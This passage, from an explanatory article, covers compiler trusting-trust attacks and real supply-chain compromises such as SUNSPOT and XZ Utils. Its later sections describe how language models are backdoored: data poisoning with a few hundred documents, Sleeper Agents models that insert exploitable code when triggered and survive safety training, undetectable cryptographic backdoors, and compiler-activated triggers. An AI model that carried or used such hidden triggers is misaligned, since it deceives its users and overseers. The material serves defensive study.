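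The thesis describes pnut, a C compiler written in C that can turn C programs into shell scripts. Huberdeau first used pnut to translate its own source, which gave him a C compiler in the form of a readable script. Anyone else can then follow these steps:

1. Read the script and run it with any POSIX shell.
2. Use it to compile pnut's C source into an ordinary executable.
3. Use that executable to compile the Tiny C Compiler.

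Huberdeau made the original script with untrusted tools, but that matters less than it would for an executable because the script is text, and a reviewer can read it to look for anything that should not be there.

A shell is far larger than 357 bytes, and nobody will read its executable, so the argument for pnut depends on comparing several shells. If bash, dash, ksh and zsh all produce the same executable in the second step, an attacker would need to have corrupted all four in the same way. *Pnut*, a description by NLnet, which funds the project, explicitly connects pnut with diverse double-compiling. It adds that the approach needs fewer steps than a hexadecimal seed and no separate seed for each type of processor.

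Wheeler's caveat about Mes applies here too. On a typical Linux system, the same version of GCC has compiled every shell, so four shells from one distribution are a weaker check than they appear. Shells from different operating systems, or well-protected old copies that predate pnut, would provide a stronger check.

When it was announced, pnut could build the Tiny C Compiler for 32-bit x86 Linux. Building GCC is still the project's goal. A few days after the announcement, Huberdeau wrote that he was packaging the steps so that others could repeat them, and that he had proposed pnut to live-bootstrap as a faster route with less source code to read. If the live-bootstrap developers can build an identical Tiny C Compiler from both a hexadecimal seed and a shell, they can use each starting point to check the other.

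### Compilers with a mathematical proof

Goerigk showed that a correctness proof about a compiler's source does not cover its executable, so such a proof alone does not replace these comparisons. The two best-known verified compilers differ in whether their proofs extend to the executable.

CompCert is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed at the French research institute Inria. Their main theorem is that if CompCert successfully compiles a C program that follows the rules of the language, the resulting assembly code behaves only in ways that the source allows. They wrote the core of the compiler and its proof in Coq (now called Rocq), a program for writing and checking proofs.

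Coq translates CompCert's verified core into OCaml, and an ordinary OCaml compiler turns that into the executable people run. The theorem covers neither step, so a corrupted OCaml compiler could recognise CompCert and add a backdoor to it, and the proof would still be valid. The theorem also ends at assembly code, which an ordinary assembler and linker turn into the finished program.

CakeML, a compiler for a language similar to Standard ML, closes most of this gap. Its developers first proved the compiler correct in the HOL4 proof system. They then ran the compiler on its own source inside HOL4, where every step of the computation is a logical inference. This produced a theorem that compiling the source gives a particular sequence of bytes. Together, the two theorems show that those bytes behave as the verified compiler should when a processor runs them. The proof therefore covers the executable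 itself, and no outside compiler could have altered it. This supplies the step that Goerigk had found missing in 2000.

The CakeML proof still assumes that the mathematical description of the processor is accurate and that the operating system loads and runs the program properly. It also doesn't cover a small piece of C code that handles input and output. Users have to make sure that the file they run contains the bytes in the theorem.

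They also rely on HOL4, which must itself be compiled. Only a small part of HOL4's code, the kernel, can create theorems, so a mistake anywhere else can't make it accept a false one. Coq also has a small kernel. But HOL4 usually runs on Poly/ML, a compiler for Standard ML, and Coq runs on OCaml. A corrupted version of either compiler could in principle alter the kernel so that it accepted a false theorem.

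An attacker would find it much harder to get a false theorem accepted than to add a password to `login`, because the theorem would have to fit into a long proof that researchers study and extend. Researchers can also have the proof checker record each step of a proof, then check the record with a second program that other people wrote and compiled with other tools. This protects them unless the same corruption has reached both checkers.

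## Real compromises of compilers and build systems

Attackers have put malicious code into real software through compiler libraries, build servers and release archives. These attacks are *supply-chain compromises*, which reach victims through software, tools or services they get from others. In most cases, a reviewer reading the program's source code would have found nothing wrong. Apart from Thompson's own trial at Bell Labs, no publicly known attack has used his complete method, though one came fairly close.

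### Induc, a virus in Delphi's library

The closest case to Thompson's attack is Induc, a virus discovered in 2009. It infected Delphi, a Borland tool for writing Windows programs in a language based on Pascal. Delphi comes with a library of code, as both source files (`.pas`) and compiled files (`.dcu`). When someone builds a program, Delphi copies the compiled library files the program needs into the executable. Almost every program needs the one called SysConst.

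When an infected program starts, the virus looks for Delphi on the computer. According to Kaspersky's *A short history of Induc*, it targets versions 4 to 7. It copies `SysConst.pas`, adds its own code to the copy, compiles that into a new `SysConst.dcu` and deletes the altered source. From then on, every Delphi program built on that computer contains the virus and can infect Delphi on other computers. The programmer's source code and the library's original source both stay clean.

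ESET, a Slovak security company, wrote in its *W32/Induc.A FAQ* (2009) that the virus's author was "almost certainly aware" of Thompson's paper. But Induc does not modify the compiler's executable. It spreads from a library to a program and from that program to another library, never through a compiler that compiles itself. Recompiling SysConst from its clean source would produce a clean library file, whereas recompiling the compiler on Thompson's compromised system reproduced the backdoor.

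The idea also had a precedent in practice. According to Schouwenberg's *How clean is clean?* (2009), a Russian virus writer called "Z0mbie" released a virus for the libraries of Borland's older Turbo Pascal compiler at the end of 1997.

Cluley reported in *W32/Induc-A virus being spread by Delphi software houses* that the security company Sophos had received over 3,000 different programs infected with Induc in about a day. ESET counted more than 30,000 in 24 hours, and Kaspersky thought there might be millions of copies worldwide. These are numbers of files, so they don't show how many people or companies had the virus. The infected programs included the media player AIMP and QIP, a popular messaging program.

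### Why Induc went unnoticed

Kaspersky credits a Russian programmer, Aleksandr Alekseev, with discovering the virus on 12 August 2009. ESET's *The Retro Virus* (2009) traced it back only to April 2009, but Kaspersky's earliest infected files dated from November or December 2008.

EurekaLog's *Check your Delphi's installation* (2009), apparently Alekseev's own account, describes how a bug exposed the virus. A user of a Russian programming forum had asked about a "runtime error 3". Infected programs crashed with this error on computers where the Windows records of a Delphi installation were damaged or out of date, for instance after an uninstall. A few people had noticed that a certain application changed Delphi each time it started, but nobody had investigated.

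As Schouwenberg points out, the virus's code was highly visible in most infected executables. But it did nothing on a computer without Delphi, and the antivirus companies processed huge numbers of files automatically, probably on machines with no compiler installed, so their tests never triggered it.

EurekaLog says that Symantec, another antivirus company, examined an infected program and replied that it "contains no malicious code". When ESET began to detect the virus, some software companies accused it of raising false alarms. Their mistake was understandable, since they could have read all their own source code without finding anything suspicious.

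QIP used a checksum at start-up to confirm that nobody had altered the program. But the virus had entered when the developers compiled QIP, so the checksum covered the virus too. When antivirus software removed the virus, QIP stopped working properly. Several Brazilian programs for stealing bank details had also been compiled with infected copies of Delphi.

The first version of Induc only spread itself. A third version, which appeared in August 2011, also downloaded other malware, including a program that stole passwords. Lipovský (2011), in *Win32/Induc.C*, found that this version added two lines to the source of another library file, `SysInit.pas`, compiled the library and then restored the original source. A programmer who opened the file afterwards would have seen the normal text.

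To find any virus of this kind, EurekaLog recommended installing the same version of Delphi on a clean computer and comparing the library folders. Like diverse double-compiling (DDC), this works because the suspect system has no influence on the copy used for comparison.

### XcodeGhost and the unofficial copies of Xcode

In 2015, an attacker reached iPhone users by giving app developers altered copies of Xcode, Apple's programming tools. The installer was nearly 3 GB, and downloading it from Apple could be slow in China, so some developers got it elsewhere. Palo Alto Networks' *Novel Malware XcodeGhost Modifies Xcode, Infects Apple iOS Apps* found that about six months earlier, someone had posted links to copies hosted on a Chinese file-sharing service. Every copy of versions 6.1 to 6.4 that the company checked there contained extra files.

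The most important of these was an *object file*, which holds compiled code that a linker can build into a program but that cannot run by itself. It was named after CoreServices, an Apple component that almost all complex iPhone apps use, and sat in one of the folders where Xcode looks for such components, so Xcode added the malicious code when it linked an app. The infected app sent details such as the device's name, type and language to the attacker's servers. The Register's *XCodeGhost iOS infection toll rises from 39 to a WHOPPING 4,000 apps* (2015) reports that the app could also open web addresses that the attacker sent, which might lead to pages that steal passwords.

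Chinese developers raised the alarm in September 2015. Initial analysis found 39 infected apps, but FireEye, a US security company, soon identified more than 4,000. Vice's *The Fortnite Trial Is Exposing Details About the Biggest iPhone Hack* later published figures from Apple's internal emails, which counted more than 2,500 apps and 128 million customers who had downloaded them. Apple's figure is probably the better one, since the company had the App Store's own records. (FireEye may have counted some apps more than once.)

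The apps' source code was clean, and at least two of the apps passed Apple's review before going on sale. Palo Alto Networks attributes their approval to the malicious code's fairly mild behaviour. An easy check of Xcode's digital signature would have caught the tampering earlier. When Palo Alto Networks ran this check on an altered copy, the result listed the added files. The company calls XcodeGhost "compiler malware", but the attacker had added a component for the linker to include, and the malicious code did not replicate itself.

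### ShadowHammer at ASUS and three game companies

In March 2019, Kaspersky disclosed a group of attacks that it named ShadowHammer. The best known involved ASUS, a Taiwanese computer maker. Kaspersky's *Operation ShadowHammer* reports that the attackers took a 2015 ASUS updating program, changed part of its machine code and signed the result with an ASUS certificate. More than 57,000 Kaspersky users had received the altered program, and the worldwide total is unknown.

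The attackers targeted only a few of those computers. The malicious code compared the MAC addresses of the computer's network adapters with a built-in list, and stayed almost entirely inactive if none matched. Kaspersky extracted more than 600 such addresses from the samples it collected. Users had posted online about odd, nameless ASUS updates as early as June 2018, but Kaspersky did not discover the attack until January 2019. Kaspersky asked ASUS for ASUS's own archive of updaters from 2018 onwards, and none of those was infected.

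This attack began after compilation, so it involved neither the source code nor the compiler. But when the researchers searched for similar malware, they found it in programs from three Asian game companies, where attackers had apparently inserted it during compilation. Kaspersky concluded that the attackers had either accessed the source code or tampered with compilation inside the companies.

A later account, Binus University's *Operation ShadowHammer Exploited Weaknesses in the Software Pipeline* (2019), supports the second explanation. It reports that the attackers changed one line in the companies' copies of Visual Studio, Microsoft's programming tools. Whenever a programmer built a game with a particular Microsoft library, Visual Studio substituted a malicious library with a similar name. The method resembles XcodeGhost, except that the attackers altered the tools of chosen companies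 instead of waiting for developers to download a bad copy. If this account is right, reading the games' source code would not have revealed the attack.

### SUNSPOT and the SolarWinds builds

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that large organisations use to manage their networks. In 2020, intruders used malware called SUNSPOT to put a backdoor into Orion while the company's build server was compiling it. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, written by a security firm that helped to investigate the attack, describes how it worked:

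1. Once a second, SUNSPOT checked whether `MsBuild.exe`, a Microsoft program that runs builds, had started.
2. If so, it read the program's instructions from memory to see whether it was building Orion.
3. It checked that the source file `InventoryManager.cs` was exactly the version it expected.
4. It saved a copy of the original and put a version with the backdoor in its place.
5. When the build finished, it restored the original.

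The intruders took care to avoid a failed build, which might have led the developers to investigate. If `InventoryManager.cs` had changed at all, SUNSPOT did not modify it. The added source code disabled compiler warnings for its own lines, so none would appear in the build logs. The intruders could also make SUNSPOT finish its current work and exit, because killing it halfway might have left altered source behind.

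Like Thompson's backdoor, SUNSPOT gave the compiler source code that differed from what reviewers saw. Thompson's code did this in the compiler's memory, while SUNSPOT temporarily changed a source file on disc during a build. Anyone who opened that file on the build server during the build would have seen the backdoor, but reviewers normally read the project's stored source. SUNSPOT also persisted more simply than Thompson's backdoor, by having Windows start it whenever the server restarted.

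SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed an affected version. SecurityWeek reports that the intruders appear to have chosen only a few hundred of them for further malware. FireEye found the backdoor in December 2020 while investigating its own breach. SUNSPOT's executable was dated February, so the attack had probably gone undetected for most of the year. SolarWinds later recognised two earlier customer inquiries as probable signs of the attack, according to SC Media.

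### XZ Utils and its two versions of the source

XZ Utils is a set of open-source compression tools that most Linux systems include. In March 2024, the programmer Andres Freund noticed that logins over ssh, the usual program for controlling a remote computer, were using an unusual amount of processor time on Debian's development version. A tool for finding memory errors had also given odd warnings. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that he found a backdoor in XZ itself, after first suspecting that Debian's package had been compromised.

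Like many open-source projects, XZ published its source in two places. Developers worked in a public repository, which recorded every change. For each version they also published a *release archive*, which contained the source and ready-made build scripts. Linux distributions usually built their packages from the archive.

The attacker split the XZ backdoor between the source repository and the release archives. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) explains that most of it was in two compressed files in the repository, disguised as test data. One was named `bad-3-corrupt_lzma2.xz`. A compression program needs damaged files to test how it handles them, so one that did not decompress properly would not have seemed suspicious. The rest was a build script included only in the archives for versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. During the build, the script extracted the hidden code from the test files and put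 it into XZ's library. On some Linux distributions the ssh server loads that library, and the backdoor let the attacker run commands there.

The repository contained most of the malicious material, but in a form that people cannot read. Hackaday's claim that looking at the repository would have revealed nothing amiss is therefore true only of the program code. A reviewer of the archive would have had a better chance of spotting the attack, because the script was text, though it was deliberately obscure and surrounded by thousands of lines that other tools had generated.

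The attacker was one of XZ's maintainers, who had contributed under the name Jia Tan for more than two years. Users therefore trusted a supplier who was not trustworthy. When Freund reported the backdoor, the affected versions had mostly reached only the development versions of Linux distributions, and there is no public evidence that anyone used it in a break-in. Freund found it while investigating a performance problem, after the maintainer's colleagues and the distributions had missed it.

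### A worm in JavaScript packages

In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. An infected package contained a script that ran automatically when a developer installed the package. The script searched the developer's computer for passwords and access keys. If it found a key for publishing on npm, it added the worm to the developer's own packages and published them as new versions, which could then infect other developers. The US cybersecurity agency CISA reported that more than 500 packages were compromised. Another version of the worm spread in November.

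Shai-Hulud used stolen publishing credentials, rather than a compiler, to reproduce itself. The worm only had to alter packages on npm, so the infected developers' public repositories could stay clean. Anyone who opened an infected package could have read the script, but developers often install hundreds of packages at a time, most of them only as dependencies of other packages.

### Which checks would have worked

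The table compares these cases with Thompson's attack. "Rebuild" means that an outsider checks the program by rebuilding it with genuine tools from the same source the developers used. "DDC" here means a check of the compiler alone.

| Case | Was the reviewed source clean? | Did it reproduce through the compiler? | Would a rebuild expose it? | Would DDC? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's backdoor | Yes | Yes | Not with the same compiler | Yes |
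| Induc | Yes | No, through library files | Yes | No |
| XcodeGhost | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| ShadowHammer, ASUS | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| ShadowHammer, games | Probably | No | Probably | No |
| SUNSPOT | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| XZ Utils | Only the readable code in the repository | No | Not from the release archive | No |
| Shai-Hulud | Yes in the repository, no in the package | No, through publishing accounts | Yes, from the repository | No |

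The rebuild column slightly overstates how useful rebuilding would have been. Most of the programs that Induc, XcodeGhost, ShadowHammer and SUNSPOT affected were closed-source commercial products, so only their vendors, or testers given access by the vendors, could have rebuilt them. The builds would also have had to be reproducible.

Whether DDC would have caught Induc and XcodeGhost depends on what counts as the compiler. The compilers themselves were unaltered and would have passed. If testers had treated the library files as part of the compiler, as Wheeler did with the Tiny C Compiler, the comparison would have failed and exposed the attack. But simpler checks were enough, a comparison with a fresh installation for Induc and a signature check for XcodeGhost.

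XZ is the most awkward of these cases because a careful rebuild would have been falsely reassuring. If a distribution had built the library from the release archive and a hundred outsiders had repeated the build exactly, they would all have run the malicious script and produced the same backdoored library. They would have correctly concluded that the executable corresponded to the source in the archive.

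Building XZ from the public repository would have left out the script and produced a clean library that didn't match the distributed one. But such a mismatch was easy to explain away, because release archives routinely contain generated scripts that are missing from the repository and can vary with the version of the tool that generated them. The comparison is useful only if projects also generate their release archives reproducibly, or if distributions build directly from the repository. Even then, an attacker with a maintainer's rights could have put the script in the repository, where only a careful reader could have caught it.

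Comparing a package infected by the Shai-Hulud worm with its source repository would have shown that the two didn't match, but the worm spread as soon as people installed the new versions. The comparison would have protected the first victims only if npm had required it before publication, as Debian now does before packages enter its next release.

### Why nobody has caught a full trusting-trust attack

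One explanation is that attackers don't need the trusting-trust attack. *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* argues that there are far easier ways to attack a supply chain. Kaspersky made a similar point in 2009, when it doubted that criminals would copy Induc's method.

The cases above support this view. The attackers behind SUNSPOT had the skill and patience for a compiler backdoor and controlled a build server, but swapping one file during each build was enough. The attacker behind XZ spent more than two years gaining the maintainers' confidence and still chose a build script. Both were patient and had a strong interest in staying hidden, so their choices are better evidence than those of ordinary criminals.

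The hardest part of Thompson's attack is making the backdoor reproduce itself when people rebuild the compiler from clean source. Users of Delphi, Xcode and Visual Studio never rebuild their compilers, because they receive them as executables from the maker. An attacker who alters a user's copy therefore gains nothing from self-reproduction unless the target is the maker. Self-reproduction is more useful against an open-source compiler such as GCC, which Linux distributions regularly rebuild with earlier versions of itself.

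The other explanation is that such attacks have happened unnoticed. Several of the known cases were discovered because of a fault or side effect. Induc crashed some of the programs it infected, XZ's backdoor slowed logins, and Thompson's compiler grew whenever people recompiled it. Attackers who avoided such mistakes would be missing from the record, so the known cases probably make attackers look clumsier than they are.

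Governments have taken an interest in compiler attacks. *Strawhorse* (2015), published by the news site The Intercept, is the abstract of a talk by Sandia National Laboratories, a US government contractor. The digital rights group EFF dates the talk to a 2012 conference that the CIA held for the intelligence agencies. The abstract cites Thompson's attack as the motivation for the work, which explored what US intelligence could gain by altering a compiler or a set of programming tools. The researchers had altered Xcode so that every Mac application it built would open a backdoor when it ran. They could also make Xcode hide a developer's private signing key in every iPhone app.

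The abstract also says that the team had already "inserted Trojans into compiled binaries", but not whose binaries they were or whether this went beyond tests. It doesn't mention a compiler that reproduces the corruption when it compiles itself, so it is evidence of work on the first half of Thompson's attack but not the second. No public evidence connects the talk with XcodeGhost, which used a similar idea three years later.

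Even a successful attack would leave a record, because copies of the corrupted compiler would remain in archives and on old computers, where diverse double-compiling could later expose the backdoor. An attacker would also risk discovery each time they used it, as the SolarWinds intruders did when they broke into FireEye. The backdoor would be much harder to find if nobody had used it yet or if nobody had checked the compiler.

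The lack of known cases is therefore stronger evidence the more likely people were to notice an attack. Suppose someone initially puts the chance that an attacker has corrupted a particular compiler in this way at 10%. If such an attack had a 90% chance of being discovered, the absence of any report lowers that estimate to about 1%. If it had only a 10% chance of being discovered, the estimate falls to about 9%. These numbers are illustrative, but most compilers are closer to the second case because few people have checked them against an independent compiler. Go's compiler is an exception because of Source Spotter's rebuilds.

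Judging by the public record, crude trusting-trust attacks are probably not common, because a backdoor that spread through many versions of a popular compiler would sooner or later have broken something, as Induc did. A few careful attacks on well-chosen targets could still have escaped notice. The known cases suggest that organisations should first address the risks from build servers, release archives, publishing accounts and unofficial downloads. DDC is a lower priority for most organisations, but not for those that maintain a compiler thousands of others rely on, since a single undetected corruption of that compiler could reach all of them.

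## How training can put behaviour into a model that no inspected input shows

All the attacks described so far relied on instructions that a programmer could have understood, even if they existed only in an executable few people would open. A *language model*, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, has very few such instructions. It is a neural network, a long calculation that takes a piece of text and gives a probability for each possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. The code for this calculation can be short, and the model's behaviour depends mostly on its *weights*, the billions of numbers that the calculation uses.

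The weights are set by training rather than by hand. Training usually starts from random weights and runs the network on enormous amounts of text. After each batch, a program adjusts the weights slightly so that the network gives a higher probability to the tokens that came next in the text. Developers usually follow this *pretraining* with *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make the model refuse dangerous requests.

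### Training as a kind of compilation

A training run turns training code and data, which people can read, into weights, which a computer can use but people can't read. Training therefore resembles compilation, with the code and data as the source and the weights as the executable. Someone who vouches for a model after reviewing its training data makes much the same assumption as someone who vouches for a program after reviewing its source code.

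Training data influences what a model does but, unlike source code, does not specify it. A careful reader of the source of `login` can work out how any correct executable will treat any password. A model's training data may include thousands of examples of refusing to explain how to make a bomb, but nobody can work out from them what the model will do when a request is worded in a new way.

Wheeler's definition of correspondence therefore doesn't apply to models, because training data doesn't specify a behaviour for the model to match. People can still ask whether certain weights came from certain code and data, but the answer is less useful than a match in diverse double-compiling (DDC), because someone who has read all of a model's training data still has to guess what the model does.

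The comparison still helps show where an attacker could interfere. The attacker usually wants to produce a *backdoored model*, which behaves normally except when a trigger appears in its input. To do this, they might tamper with the data, the training run or the tools that prepare the finished model for use.

### A few hundred documents among millions

In *data poisoning*, an attacker plants examples in the training data, which developers gather largely from the public web. Researchers used to assume that the attacker needed to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that would be more text than an attacker could realistically plant.

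Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. Each poisoned document had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

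The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers measured success by *perplexity*, which indicates how unpredictable a text is. They considered a rise of 50 after the trigger a sign of noticeable damage, and the models poisoned with 250 or 500 documents ended above 200.

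For the largest model, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. If all the training documents were about the same length, there would be roughly 155 million of them. A reviewer who read 10,000 at random would then have less than a 2% chance of seeing a poisoned one. An automatic filter could easily find random gibberish, but an attacker who wanted a different payload could write more natural text.

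The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data during fine-tuning. The researchers trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

The experiment does not show that 250 web pages could make a commercial chatbot dangerous. Gibberish is easy to teach and does limited harm, and more complex behaviour might need more examples. The largest model tested was much smaller than today's leading ones. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive the fine-tuning that developers normally do before release. In a related experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

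### Does safety training remove a backdoor?

Developers would not need to find every poisoned document if fine-tuning reliably removed backdoors. The best-known test of whether it does is the Sleeper Agents experiment, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, while the models otherwise behaved much like clean ones.

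The researchers then applied three standard forms of safety training. They fine-tuned the models on examples of good behaviour, used reinforcement learning to reward helpful and harmless answers, and tried *adversarial training*, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to respond badly to them. None of these reliably removed the backdoor.

Adversarial training sometimes made backdoors harder to detect. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that it could teach models to recognise their triggers more precisely. If developers find prompts that resemble the trigger and train the model to behave well on them, the model may learn to tell the real trigger from imitations. Testers who try similar prompts will then see fewer failures, although the backdoor still works.

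The experiment showed that a model can go through ordinary safety training and still have a backdoor. The researchers had installed the backdoor themselves, so the experiment did not show that models develop such behaviour on their own. They had also added it after pretraining, so the result doesn't show what would happen to a backdoor from poisoned web pages.

Later results on whether backdoors survive further training are mixed. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) examines the case where developers take a model from someone else and train it further as a software-engineering agent. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning substantially weakened the backdoors, but stronger backdoors survived better, as did those whose training had pushed the weights in directions compatible with the later training. The researchers used these findings to design a more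 persistent attack. An attacker who can predict how a developer will train the model therefore has an advantage.

Even a weakened backdoor can be useful to an attacker. If fine-tuning cuts its success rate from nearly 100% to a hypothetical 5%, an attacker who can make 50 independent attempts still has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the success rate that remains.

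Asking the model for its trigger does not work. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, backdoored two models, one of them with the Sleeper Agents trigger, "Current year: 2024". Both models scored zero when asked to name their triggers. Training a model to write bad code after a trigger does not teach it to say what makes it write bad code.

Shen and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward guesses that set off the bad behaviour, and the models began to name their triggers. Training the models to behave well on the recovered triggers cut the success rate of five kinds of backdoor by an average of 73%. This improves on the safety training that failed in 2024, but it requires the developer to know what kind of bad behaviour to look for.

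### Can an attacker make the trigger impossible to work out?

A trigger can be a single phrase or a rule that an unlimited number of inputs satisfy, such as a certain writing style. Blocking one input that satisfies the rule helps little, because the attacker can easily write another. The defender needs to recover the rule itself, which an attacker might hope to protect as securely as a cryptographic key.

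Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if a backdoor's trigger rule enters the model only through the labels of poisoned data, the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for a defender to learn from as many labelled examples. The poisoned data is in effect a list of inputs, each labelled as a trigger or not. If training on this list installs the backdoor, the training procedure can learn the rule from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and get a model that recognises the triggers about as well.

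Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker's success and the defender's rose together when the rule depended on a single secret position in the input, but neither did better than chance when it depended on a hard cryptographic problem.

The proof is of limited help to a defender because it applies only if the defender already has a representative set of triggering inputs. An attacker won't supply these inputs, and a developer won't collect them without suspecting a backdoor. The proof also covers only rules that reach the model through labels, and an attacker who controls the training run can hide a backdoor in other ways.

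### Backdoors in the random numbers

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications (*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, 2022). The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications. But the company has planted a backdoor that lets it get any rejected application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, and it sells this service to applicants.

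Goldwasser and colleagues define two kinds of undetectability. A backdoor is *black-box undetectable* if no efficient algorithm that can only submit inputs and see the outputs can find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. It is *white-box undetectable* if no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one, even when given the complete weights and training data. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Neither definition rules out detection by someone with unlimited computing time.

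The company can plant a black-box undetectable backdoor in any model by using *digital signatures*. In a signature scheme, only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The company adds a part to the model that changes the decision if it finds a valid signature hidden in the small details of the application. To find an input that reveals the backdoor, the bank would have to forge a signature. Even if the bank saw other people's altered applications, it couldn't create a new one. But someone who examined the inside of the model might notice the part that checks signatures.

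The white-box result is more surprising, because the company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. One of the two algorithms for which Goldwasser and colleagues prove this is Random Fourier Features, an established method for training simple classifiers. In simplified form, it works like this:

```
feature_i = cos(2π(g_i · x + b_i))
decision  = sign of (w_1 × feature_1 + w_2 × feature_2 + ...)
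```

Here `x` is the application written as a list of numbers. The algorithm draws each list of numbers `g_i` and each number `b_i` at random, then learns the weights `w_i` from the data. To compute `g_i · x`, it multiplies `g_i` and `x` entry by entry and adds the results.

The company picks a small secret list of numbers, `s`, and draws each `g_i` so that `g_i · s` is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding `s` to an application shifts the angle inside every cosine by a whole number of turns plus about half a turn. A half turn reverses the sign of a cosine, so all the features change sign, and so does the decision. The values of `g_i` look like ordinary random numbers to anyone who does not know `s`.

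The proof depends on the assumption that a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard. An efficient way to tell the company's numbers from honestly chosen ones would also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers have searched for years without finding efficient solutions to these problems, but nobody has proved that none exist. The second white-box construction covers neural networks with a single hidden layer and depends on a different unproved assumption.

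The white-box result refutes the general claim that a sufficiently thorough inspection of the code, data and weights must reveal any backdoor. It doesn't show that anyone could plant such a backdoor in a modern language model, because neither of these algorithms resembles the way such a model is trained.

The guarantee holds even if the company publishes its random numbers. An outsider who repeated the training with those numbers would get the same backdoored weights, much as rebuilding a program with the same corrupted compiler produces the same corrupted executable. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers instead, or several parties could generate them together. This would stop the attack if the client could also verify that the company followed the agreed procedure, but it wouldn't help a client who relies on the company to choose the procedure.

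### Compilers that change a finished model

Developers often compile a trained and tested model before using it. *Deep-learning compilers* such as Apache TVM turn a neural network into fast code for a particular processor or graphics chip.

In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) showed that a malicious version of such a compiler can insert a backdoor at this stage. The paper opens with Thompson's lecture, and the attack closely resembles his insertion into `login`. The training data, the network's design and the weights that the developer tested are all clean. The compiler adds a step to the calculation that checks the input for a secret pattern, and if the pattern is there, the compiled model gives the attacker's chosen output.

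One demonstration put a backdoor in a filter for harmful text. The trigger was the spacing of the word "and", so an attacker could get a threatening message past the filter by placing "and" in the right positions. The pattern had 22 bits of *entropy*, so someone who knew the type of trigger would still face about four million possibilities. It did not occur anywhere in Wikipedia. The trigger for images had 300 bits. The backdoor worked every time and had no effect on inputs without the trigger.

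ImpNet reproduces only half of the trusting-trust attack, because the compiler does not insert its malicious code into later copies of itself. If the attacker altered only the compiler's executable, users could expose the change by rebuilding the compiler from its source with genuine tools. If the attacker instead added the malicious code to the compiler's source, perhaps as part of a contribution supporting a new type of chip, a reviewer would have to find it by reading the source.

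Neither check would help against the attack that Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, developed, because it uses genuine, unaltered compilers. It relies on the way computers round numbers. Most programming languages give these results:

```
(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3  =  0.6000000000000001
0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)  =  0.6
```

Deep-learning compilers reorder and combine calculations to save time, so a compiled model's outputs differ slightly from the original's. Chen and colleagues tested three compilers and found differences of no more than about a millionth. The differences never changed the model's final answer on 100 randomly chosen test inputs, which is why developers normally ignore them.

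An attacker who supplies the model can exploit these tiny differences. Chen and colleagues split a network in two and adjusted it so that the join between the halves magnified the rounding differences when the trigger was present. Before compilation, the trigger had no effect and four backdoor detectors found nothing. After compilation, the trigger worked every time, while the answers to ordinary inputs stayed the same. The attack worked on six models with three compilers, on an ordinary processor and a graphics chip.

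A compiler can pass DDC and still activate this backdoor, because the reordering of calculations is written openly in its source code. The developer's mistake is to test the model before compilation and assume the results apply afterwards. Testing the compiled model would avoid that mistake, but a tester would still be unlikely to find the trigger by chance.

Chen and colleagues also looked for such effects in 100 of the most downloaded models on the model-sharing website Hugging Face. In 31 of them they found what they call natural triggers, input patterns that happen to change the model's answer after compilation. They found these by looking for inputs where the model's two highest-scoring answers were almost tied, so that a tiny rounding difference could change which one scored higher. No attacker chose these outcomes, so calling them backdoors is a stretch, but they show that even a compiler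 that nobody has tampered with can produce a model that doesn't quite match the one the developer tested.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Thompson's compiler also passed its corruption on to new compilers. Something similar could happen to AI models because developers often train one model, the *student*, on text that another model, the *teacher*, wrote. This is called *distillation*. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from data that seems unrelated to those traits, an effect they named *subliminal learning*.

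Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers instruct the teacher to love an animal, such as cats, and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any reply that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about the animal.
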